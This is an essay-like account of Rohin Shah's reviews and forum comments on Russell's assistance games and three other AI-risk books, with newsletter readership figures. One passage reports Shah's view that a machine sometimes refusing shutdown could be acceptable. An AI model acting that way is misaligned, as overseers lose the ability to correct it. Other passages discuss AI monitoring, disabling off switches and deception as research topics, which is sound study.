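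Shah later applied similar reasoning to propaganda. In an exchange on his quick takes page, he suggested that human fact-checkers fall behind partly because people enjoy creating controversy more than checking facts, which would not be true of AI, though he called this "unreliable armchair reasoning". The other participant expected each political camp to build fact-checking systems with blind spots for its own side's propaganda. Shah thought this was probably right, but that such systems might still fight propaganda best by giving honest counterarguments.

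The same difficulty applies to social norms. Penalties work best when people agree on what counts as a violation, and machines loyal to their owners might argue endlessly about whether one had occurred. Shah's suggestion shows that Russell's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, but there isn't enough evidence to say which of them is right.

### What Shah later said about assistance games

Shah returned to Russell's proposal in several forum comments in 2022. In one, he called assistance games "math poetry about what we want" and compared them to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He thought both describe a good outcome without explaining how to build a machine that would bring it about.

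He still thought that many of the usual objections were weak. Parents who cared about an angry toddler would not grant its wish that they were dead, and Shah saw nothing wrong with a machine that sometimes refused to be turned off for similar reasons. He was also not troubled that the machine would end up pursuing a fixed goal, because it would have good reason to get the goal right first. A machine with a billion years ahead of it would lose only a millionth of that time by spending a thousand years on one question. The delay would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the future.

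Both replies assume that the machine has the right model of how behaviour reveals preferences. Shah acknowledged that the "safety margins" might be very narrow, so a small error in this model could be catastrophic. He agreed with a reader's objection that the margins are even narrower if nobody can switch the machine off. But he doubted that a machine would easily miss the abundant evidence that people don't want to be murdered. If narrow margins had been the only drawback, he would have wanted a large part of the field to work on assistance games.

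Shah's main objection to assistance games was that they did not fit the way AI was developing. In a discussion that opened on 23 June 2022 about whether CIRL was a promising agenda, he called assistance games "a pretty great framework" but said they did not seem to work as a solution if advanced AI came from scaled-up deep learning.

Shah reasoned that training a neural network is a search through a huge number of programs for one that scores well, and that the intelligence is in the program the search finds. For Russell's approach to make such a system safe, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn from watching them. But designers only constrain what it does on the training examples. Many programs would behave identically on those examples, and only some would reason the way Russell wants. Shah thought that researchers who tried to solve this problem would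 end up reinventing much of the work that others in alignment were already doing.

This objection is sharper than the one in AN #69, which treated inner alignment as one of several additional problems to solve alongside Russell's. By 2022 Shah was arguing that it was an obstacle to applying Russell's theory to any system people might want to use it on. But he would have been excited about assistance games if advanced AI had seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers could build the uncertainty in.

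In another exchange that year, a more dismissive critic estimated that CIRL did less than 5% of the conceptual work of solving alignment, whatever kind of AI people built. Shah had at first attributed the disagreement to different expectations about deep learning, but he withdrew that explanation when the critic pointed out that the objection did not depend on them. Shah estimated about a 50% chance that the objection would doom the approach. He said that if there were no other objections, those odds would make the approach obviously worth pursuing. He compared assistance games to the rocket equation, which is a good reason to be excited even though it leaves most of the work of reaching the Moon undone.

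### Assistance games with neural networks

Three years later, a group that included Russell showed that deep learning and assistance games could work together. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the human knows which house to build. Earlier methods for solving assistance games would have required the assistant to consider the possible houses one at a time, but there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ of them, far too many for that.

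The researchers adapted AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Their network predicts what the human will do next and which blocks belong in the finished house, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its own moves. It did better than assistants that learned to act without planning or learned by imitating people. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a house.

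AssistanceZero addresses one of Shah's practical complaints, that nobody had great techniques for handling explicit probabilities over very large sets of possible goals. It is such a technique for at least one large set. It does not address his main objection, because the researchers built in the uncertainty by hand, designing the network to predict the human's goal and the planner to use that prediction. A language model trained on text and rewards has no part designed for that purpose.

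Minecraft also makes the problem easier. A house is a definite arrangement of blocks, so during training the researchers could give the assistant a correct reward for every block it placed. No one can write down such a reward for everything people care about. The researchers also needed a model of how players build, and even a good one would be little help in predicting how people make choices in the rest of their lives. The experiment makes assistance games look more practical for tasks with a clear end point, but it doesn't test whether they would keep a much more capable machine under control.

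By then Shah was working at Google DeepMind, and in *rohinmshah's shortform* he discussed the approach his team had published in 2025. The team proposed to train models to be aligned, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work of other AI. It would also use security measures, such as monitoring and access control, to limit the harm a misaligned model could do if the training failed.

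The security measures fit Carey's advice that a last safeguard should not depend on the machine understanding people correctly. Shah thought the two defences could scale to superintelligence, though he expected surprises. He described his own plan, to the extent he had one, as forecasting capabilities and risks some way ahead, working out how to deal with them, and repeating the process. Russell wanted to replace the foundations of AI before machines became too powerful to correct. Shah accepted that safety methods must at some point carry over from systems that cannot take control to ones that can, but he expected that step to be much smaller than the one from Gemini 3, a Google model released in November 2025, to superintelligence.

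## Reviews of three other books and how readers used the reviews

Shah was less critical of each of the three books he reviewed in 2020 than he was of Russell's. Unlike Russell's book, they did not propose a solution to the problem Shah worked on. Toby Ord's book compared threats to humanity's future, Nancy Leveson's was about accidents in engineering, and Brian Christian's was a history of machine learning and alignment.

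### The Precipice and the risk from AI

Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so. He compares existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential, and finds that natural ones, such as asteroids, are small compared with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Shah reviewed the book in AN #93, *The Precipice we're standing at* (2020), and enjoyed it more than he had expected. He had not seen anyone compare these risks from a single perspective before, and he especially liked Ord's constant attention to what people do and don't know.

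Shah's main comment on the AI chapter was about an endnote in which Ord describes powerful AI as a model-based learner. Such a system learns to predict the results of its actions and looks for ones with good results, so it can choose something it has never tried, such as disabling its off switch. A model-free learner doesn't make these predictions and instead repeats whatever has earned reward in the past. It would normally have to try an action several times before learning to rely on it, and it is less clear how it would come up with a new way to resist people.

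Shah thought the usual arguments about AI seeking survival and resources held for a model-based system if it had learned a good model and used it well. He added that the two kinds of learner seem similar enough that the distinction may not matter in practice. He praised the clearer argument but did not say that powerful AI would work this way. In August 2019 he had told interviewers he doubted that future systems would divide neatly into an objective and a model of the world.

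Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 1 in 10, more than half of his 1 in 6 total for all risks. To get this estimate, he multiplies a 1 in 2 chance that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) arrives this century by a 1 in 5 chance that it then leads to catastrophe.

Shah also estimated the risk at 1 in 10, but his estimate covered all of time and assumed no additional effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. If AGI is bound to arrive eventually, his figure implies a risk of about 1 in 10 once it does, half of Ord's 1 in 5, and any extra safety work by longtermists should lower it further. This is why Shah could describe Ord as a bit more pessimistic even though both gave a figure of 1 in 10. He placed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano between them, with an estimate that AI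 would reduce the future's expected value by 10% over all time.

The estimate came from the 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Shah gave roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even without further work by longtermists. The remaining 10% excludes other ways AI could ruin the future, such as people gradually losing control of an economy run by machines. Ord's category of existential catastrophe is broader, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing.

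Shah gave the most weight to his expectation that AI would develop gradually. He expected systems to fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers to fix the underlying faults instead of patching the symptoms. His example was the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery of bias in AI systems. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to understand, because they would use concepts closer to human ones. He thought an extinction of this kind would almost certainly involve deception, and he would be very surprised if nobody had first caught an AI system deceiving people in a less harmful case.

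Another of Shah's reasons was that the institutions building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. But Ord argues that if many groups can build a dangerous system, the most optimistic one may go ahead even though the others judge it unsafe. He adds that researchers might accept a risk to themselves for large personal benefits, although the gamble would be a bad one for the world. Shah included both points in his summary of the book but did not answer them in his opinion section.

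Shah warned readers not to take the comparison of numbers too seriously. He probably chose ten partly because it is a round number, and he didn't think he could easily tell a 1 in 5 risk from a 1 in 20 one. He still wanted more people to publish estimates, even invented ones, because numbers make it easier to find where people disagree. He particularly wanted them from researchers who disagreed with him more, such as those at MIRI.

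### Engineering a Safer World

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that safety engineers have concentrated too much on reliability. A machine is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and safe if it does not cause harm. In AN #112, Shah gives the example of a water tank. Using a stronger material makes the tank more reliable, because it is less likely to burst. But if it does burst, the water will be at a much higher pressure and may do far more damage. Software can also be reliable but unsafe, because a program can perfectly follow a specification that is wrong.

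Leveson also criticises tracing an accident to a single root cause, often a person. Before Flight 965 crashed, its pilots had clearance to fly towards a navigation point called Rozo, marked R on their paper charts. One of them entered R into the flight computer, which displayed a list that did not include Rozo. The pilot picked the first item, and the plane turned and hit a mountain. The official report blamed the pilots. Leveson points out that the computer and the charts used different names for the same places, and a court later held the software's manufacturer 17% liable.

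In her alternative, safety depends on control at many levels. A regulator constrains a company, its managers constrain the operators, and the operators constrain the machine. Each needs an accurate understanding of what it controls, and many accidents happen because that understanding is wrong. An investigator using this approach looks for failures at every level and usually finds several things to fix.

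Shah thought this approach would be useful for understanding how AI affects society, which has many interacting levels like those Leveson describes. For example, if AI produced dangerous technologies faster than people could prepare for them, one control might be requiring AI systems to report important inventions to a committee. He thought AI governance researchers were already doing similar work under other names.

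He found the approach less helpful for technical alignment, which often deals with a single neural network. A network that recognises images has levels, with some parts detecting edges and others detecting dogs' faces. But researchers had no good way to describe or control the intermediate levels of an advanced system. They could only choose what to reward or speculate about what was happening inside.

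Shah then described his own work in Leveson's terms. A system that tries to do what its operator wants satisfies one constraint, and society could add others. His reservation therefore applies to giving a system the right aims, not to everything an AI company does for safety. The monitoring and access controls that his team at Google DeepMind later proposed are close to what Leveson recommends, because they limit the damage when one part of the system fails.

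Two readers commenting on the review disagreed about how much AI researchers could learn from the book. One, who worked on software reliability, wanted people in AI safety to spend more time on how real systems fail today. The other doubted that constraints could contain an AGI, and expected only the chapters on hazard analysis and safety culture to be of much use. The second reader also questioned Leveson's claim that her methods are better than conventional ones, since the oil and gas industry takes safety seriously and has mostly not adopted them. Shah had reported her criticisms of conventional engineering without checking them against an industry that still relies on it.

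### The Alignment Problem

Christian's book begins with failures of existing systems, then covers the history of reinforcement learning, and ends with attempts to make machines pursue what people want. Shah reviewed it in AN #120 and in a longer post, *The Alignment Problem* (2020), for which he got permission to reproduce several long passages. He already knew most of the ideas, and often who had thought of them, but he enjoyed reading how each person arrived at them. He compared the book to a well-organised literature survey that was also fun to read.

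One of the passages is about simulated creatures whose rewards evolved over many generations. Those that liked being near trees tended to survive, because trees hid them from predators. But as each creature aged, it got better at getting what it liked, until it never left the trees and starved. This usually happened after it had reproduced, so evolution did not remove the fault. The rewards had worked well only while the creatures were bad at pursuing them. Shah presented the story as an example of how inner alignment problems arise.

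In another passage, researchers building a model of pneumonia patients found that it rated people with asthma as low-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept them alive. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have taken that treatment away. Shah called this one of the best examples he had seen of why people need to be able to inspect models. The researchers noticed the error because this model was made of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same pattern, but no one could see it.

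Shah raised no disagreement with the book, but he may still have had some, since he sometimes left objections out of his opinions. A history also contains less to dispute than a proposal like Russell's. When someone nominated the post for a retrospective review of writing from 2020, Shah assumed that the nomination was really for the book, but said he continued to "stand by the claims within". Those claims were easy to stand by because they mostly described the book and praised its storytelling.

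*Alignment Newsletter* (2018), Shah's index on the forum LessWrong, lists the titles of the newsletter's 173 issues, and none of them names a fifth book. But most titles mention only one item from the issue, and the first 53 issues have no descriptive titles, so he may have covered other books briefly.

### Who read the newsletter

The newsletter had 889 subscribers in April 2019 and 2,443 two years later. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah estimated that AI safety researchers would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889, even if most of them had subscribed. He looked up 25 subscribers at random to find out who the rest were. Six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk, and others included students and people at AI startups. He could not easily find five of the 25. He found it very hard to tell why people he didn't already know had subscribed.

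Just over half of subscribers opened a typical issue in 2019 and about 39% did in 2021, but the list had grown, so the number of people opening it roughly doubled, from 450 to 950. The share who clicked on a link fell from between 10% and 15% to 4%, or about 100 people in both years. Shah suggested that his summaries had become detailed enough for readers to feel less need to see the original. If so, more people were relying on his account of a work without checking it. These figures are averages for the whole newsletter, so they don't show how many people read a book review or went on to read the book.

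In 2021 Shah asked readers to rate parts of the newsletter from 1 ("Useless") to 5 ("This is amazing!"). He received 66 responses, including at least one duplicate. The newsletter as a whole scored 4.47 and its regular summaries 4.27. His opinions scored 3.95, although he had called them "probably the key feature" two years earlier. Long summaries that took up a whole issue, such as AN #69, scored lowest at 3.88.

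The last result surprised Shah because readers had told him, unprompted, that they liked the long summaries. He said he would probably write fewer, and one reader replied that they would be sad to see them go. The gap between 3.88 and 3.95 is too small to mean much with so few responses, and nobody rated the book reviews separately. People who worked in the field were also more likely to respond than the typical reader, and those who disliked the newsletter had probably stopped reading it.

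LessWrong readers can vote on posts, and AN #69 has a score of 60, the second highest of any numbered issue. The issues with the reviews of *The Precipice*, *Engineering a Safer World* and *The Alignment Problem* have scores of 24, 26 and 13. Readers may have thought the *Human Compatible* review was much the best, or they may just have been more interested in Russell. Votes also depend on how a review is published. On the Alignment Forum, a related site with its own scores, AN #120 has 9 points and the longer post about the same book has 49.

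AN #69 also drew more comments than the others, with 12 against none, two and four. One reader said the review had made them more likely to read all of *Human Compatible*, because they seemed to disagree with much of Shah's summary. Another quoted the book's only paragraph on controlling a machine that nobody understands, in which Russell writes that if this were the task, "we would be toast". That reader thought it unfortunate that Russell gave the subject so little space.

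A third reader challenged Shah's claim that a machine that had finished learning would know that people don't like to be killed. The reader replied that such a machine might predict the world perfectly well without using categories like "human" or "killed", and so attach the wrong values to people. Shah said he would count that as a false belief about the reward. The reader was wary of calling a belief false if it made the same predictions as the true one, since more observation would never correct it.

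The comments also contain Shah's fullest explanation of his main disagreement with Russell. He described a system inspired by the book, in which explicit algorithms plan and reason while neural networks only supply low-level information, much as eyesight does for people. Its designers could inspect the planning directly and would have no inner alignment problem. Shah had left this explanation out of the newsletter because he was unsure he understood the disagreement and did not want to misstate another person's beliefs to a thousand readers. When he copied the review to the Effective Altruism Forum, he did not include the comments but told readers they were worth reading.

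### How other writers used the reviews

A CHAI staff member helping with the launch of Russell's book asked people to post honest reviews on Amazon and elsewhere, because having many reviews would make the book easier to find. Someone suggested that Shah post his. He replied that Amazon would not let him write a review because he used his account so rarely, but that he might try Goodreads.

In his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander explained Russell's proposal with enthusiasm but skipped what he called "a lot of controversial math". He directed more technical readers to an article by Yudkowsky and to discussion in the newsletter for "deeper criticisms of CIRL". The newsletter link led to AN #69, which contained criticisms but also Shah's reply to Yudkowsky. There is no record of how many readers followed it. In 2018, the newsletter gained 29 subscribers in a week when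 the same blog mentioned it, but LessWrong also promoted an issue that week.

A discussion under Alex Turner's review, *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, shows why people near CHAI might have hesitated to comment in public. One commenter wondered why Russell did not explain his research in more technical detail, and wrote that even graduate students at the centre apparently knew little about it. The commenter removed the remark, consulted Shah, and then restored it. Another participant warned that people become less willing to talk when they are quoted in ways that reflect badly on their organisation, and said they would now be more likely to stay silent when asked about CHAI. They said that anyone who might be quoted has to spend time making sure the quotation isn't misleading, and that some people might also fear for their jobs. Shah had published his disagreements with Russell anyway, but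 others at the centre may have had objections they did not publish.

Nora Belrose cited the *Human Compatible* review in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), part of a debate about whether governments should pause AI development. She argued that alignment research makes little progress when researchers have no capable systems to study. As an example, she wrote that Russell's work on assistance games was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and linked to Shah's review and to comments by Turner.

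A commenter checked both links and objected that neither supported the claim. The commenter searched Shah's review for the word "deep" and found no support for it, and one of the results described a paper that had applied deep learning to a version of the assistance game. The closest match was a statement that Russell's proposal would require a change in the whole way people do AI. Shah confirmed that this was his paraphrase of Russell. He said it was inaccurate to claim that he thought assistance games were mostly irrelevant, and that citing this review as evidence made especially little sense, although he was by then mildly against more work on them.

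Belrose was right about Turner, who told the commenter he was moderately confident that assistance games were mostly irrelevant. She could also have found better support in Shah's 2022 forum comments, where he doubted that assistance games would work as a solution for scaled-up deep learning. But that claim is narrower than irrelevance, and it isn't in the 2019 review.

### Shah's advice to readers

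Shah's 2021 advice not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work applied even to readers who trusted his judgement completely. When he was unimpressed by a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. He also chose what to highlight based on whether other alignment researchers would benefit from knowing about it, not on how much good the work would do. A paper could make valuable progress on a familiar problem and still contain little that most researchers needed to know. He suggested that busy readers use his database of summaries to look up papers as they came across them, instead of reading every issue.

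In 2019 he had described a more general danger. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all adopt a belief because it appeared there. Each would then see that the others agreed and become more confident, although the belief had come from one writer. He received a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks, so he had little feedback to help him detect this. The silence could mean that readers found his views reasonable, or that he was telling them what they already thought.

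Shah was not very worried, because each issue contained so much that no single idea was likely to spread widely unless it was a large one that he repeated often. His best example was his opposition to the way Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought about AI safety, but many researchers still held their view. By 2021, however, the newsletter had almost three times as many subscribers, and he was covering fewer works at greater length. His reasoning also applied less to an issue like AN #69, where one book and his opinion of it filled most of the issue.
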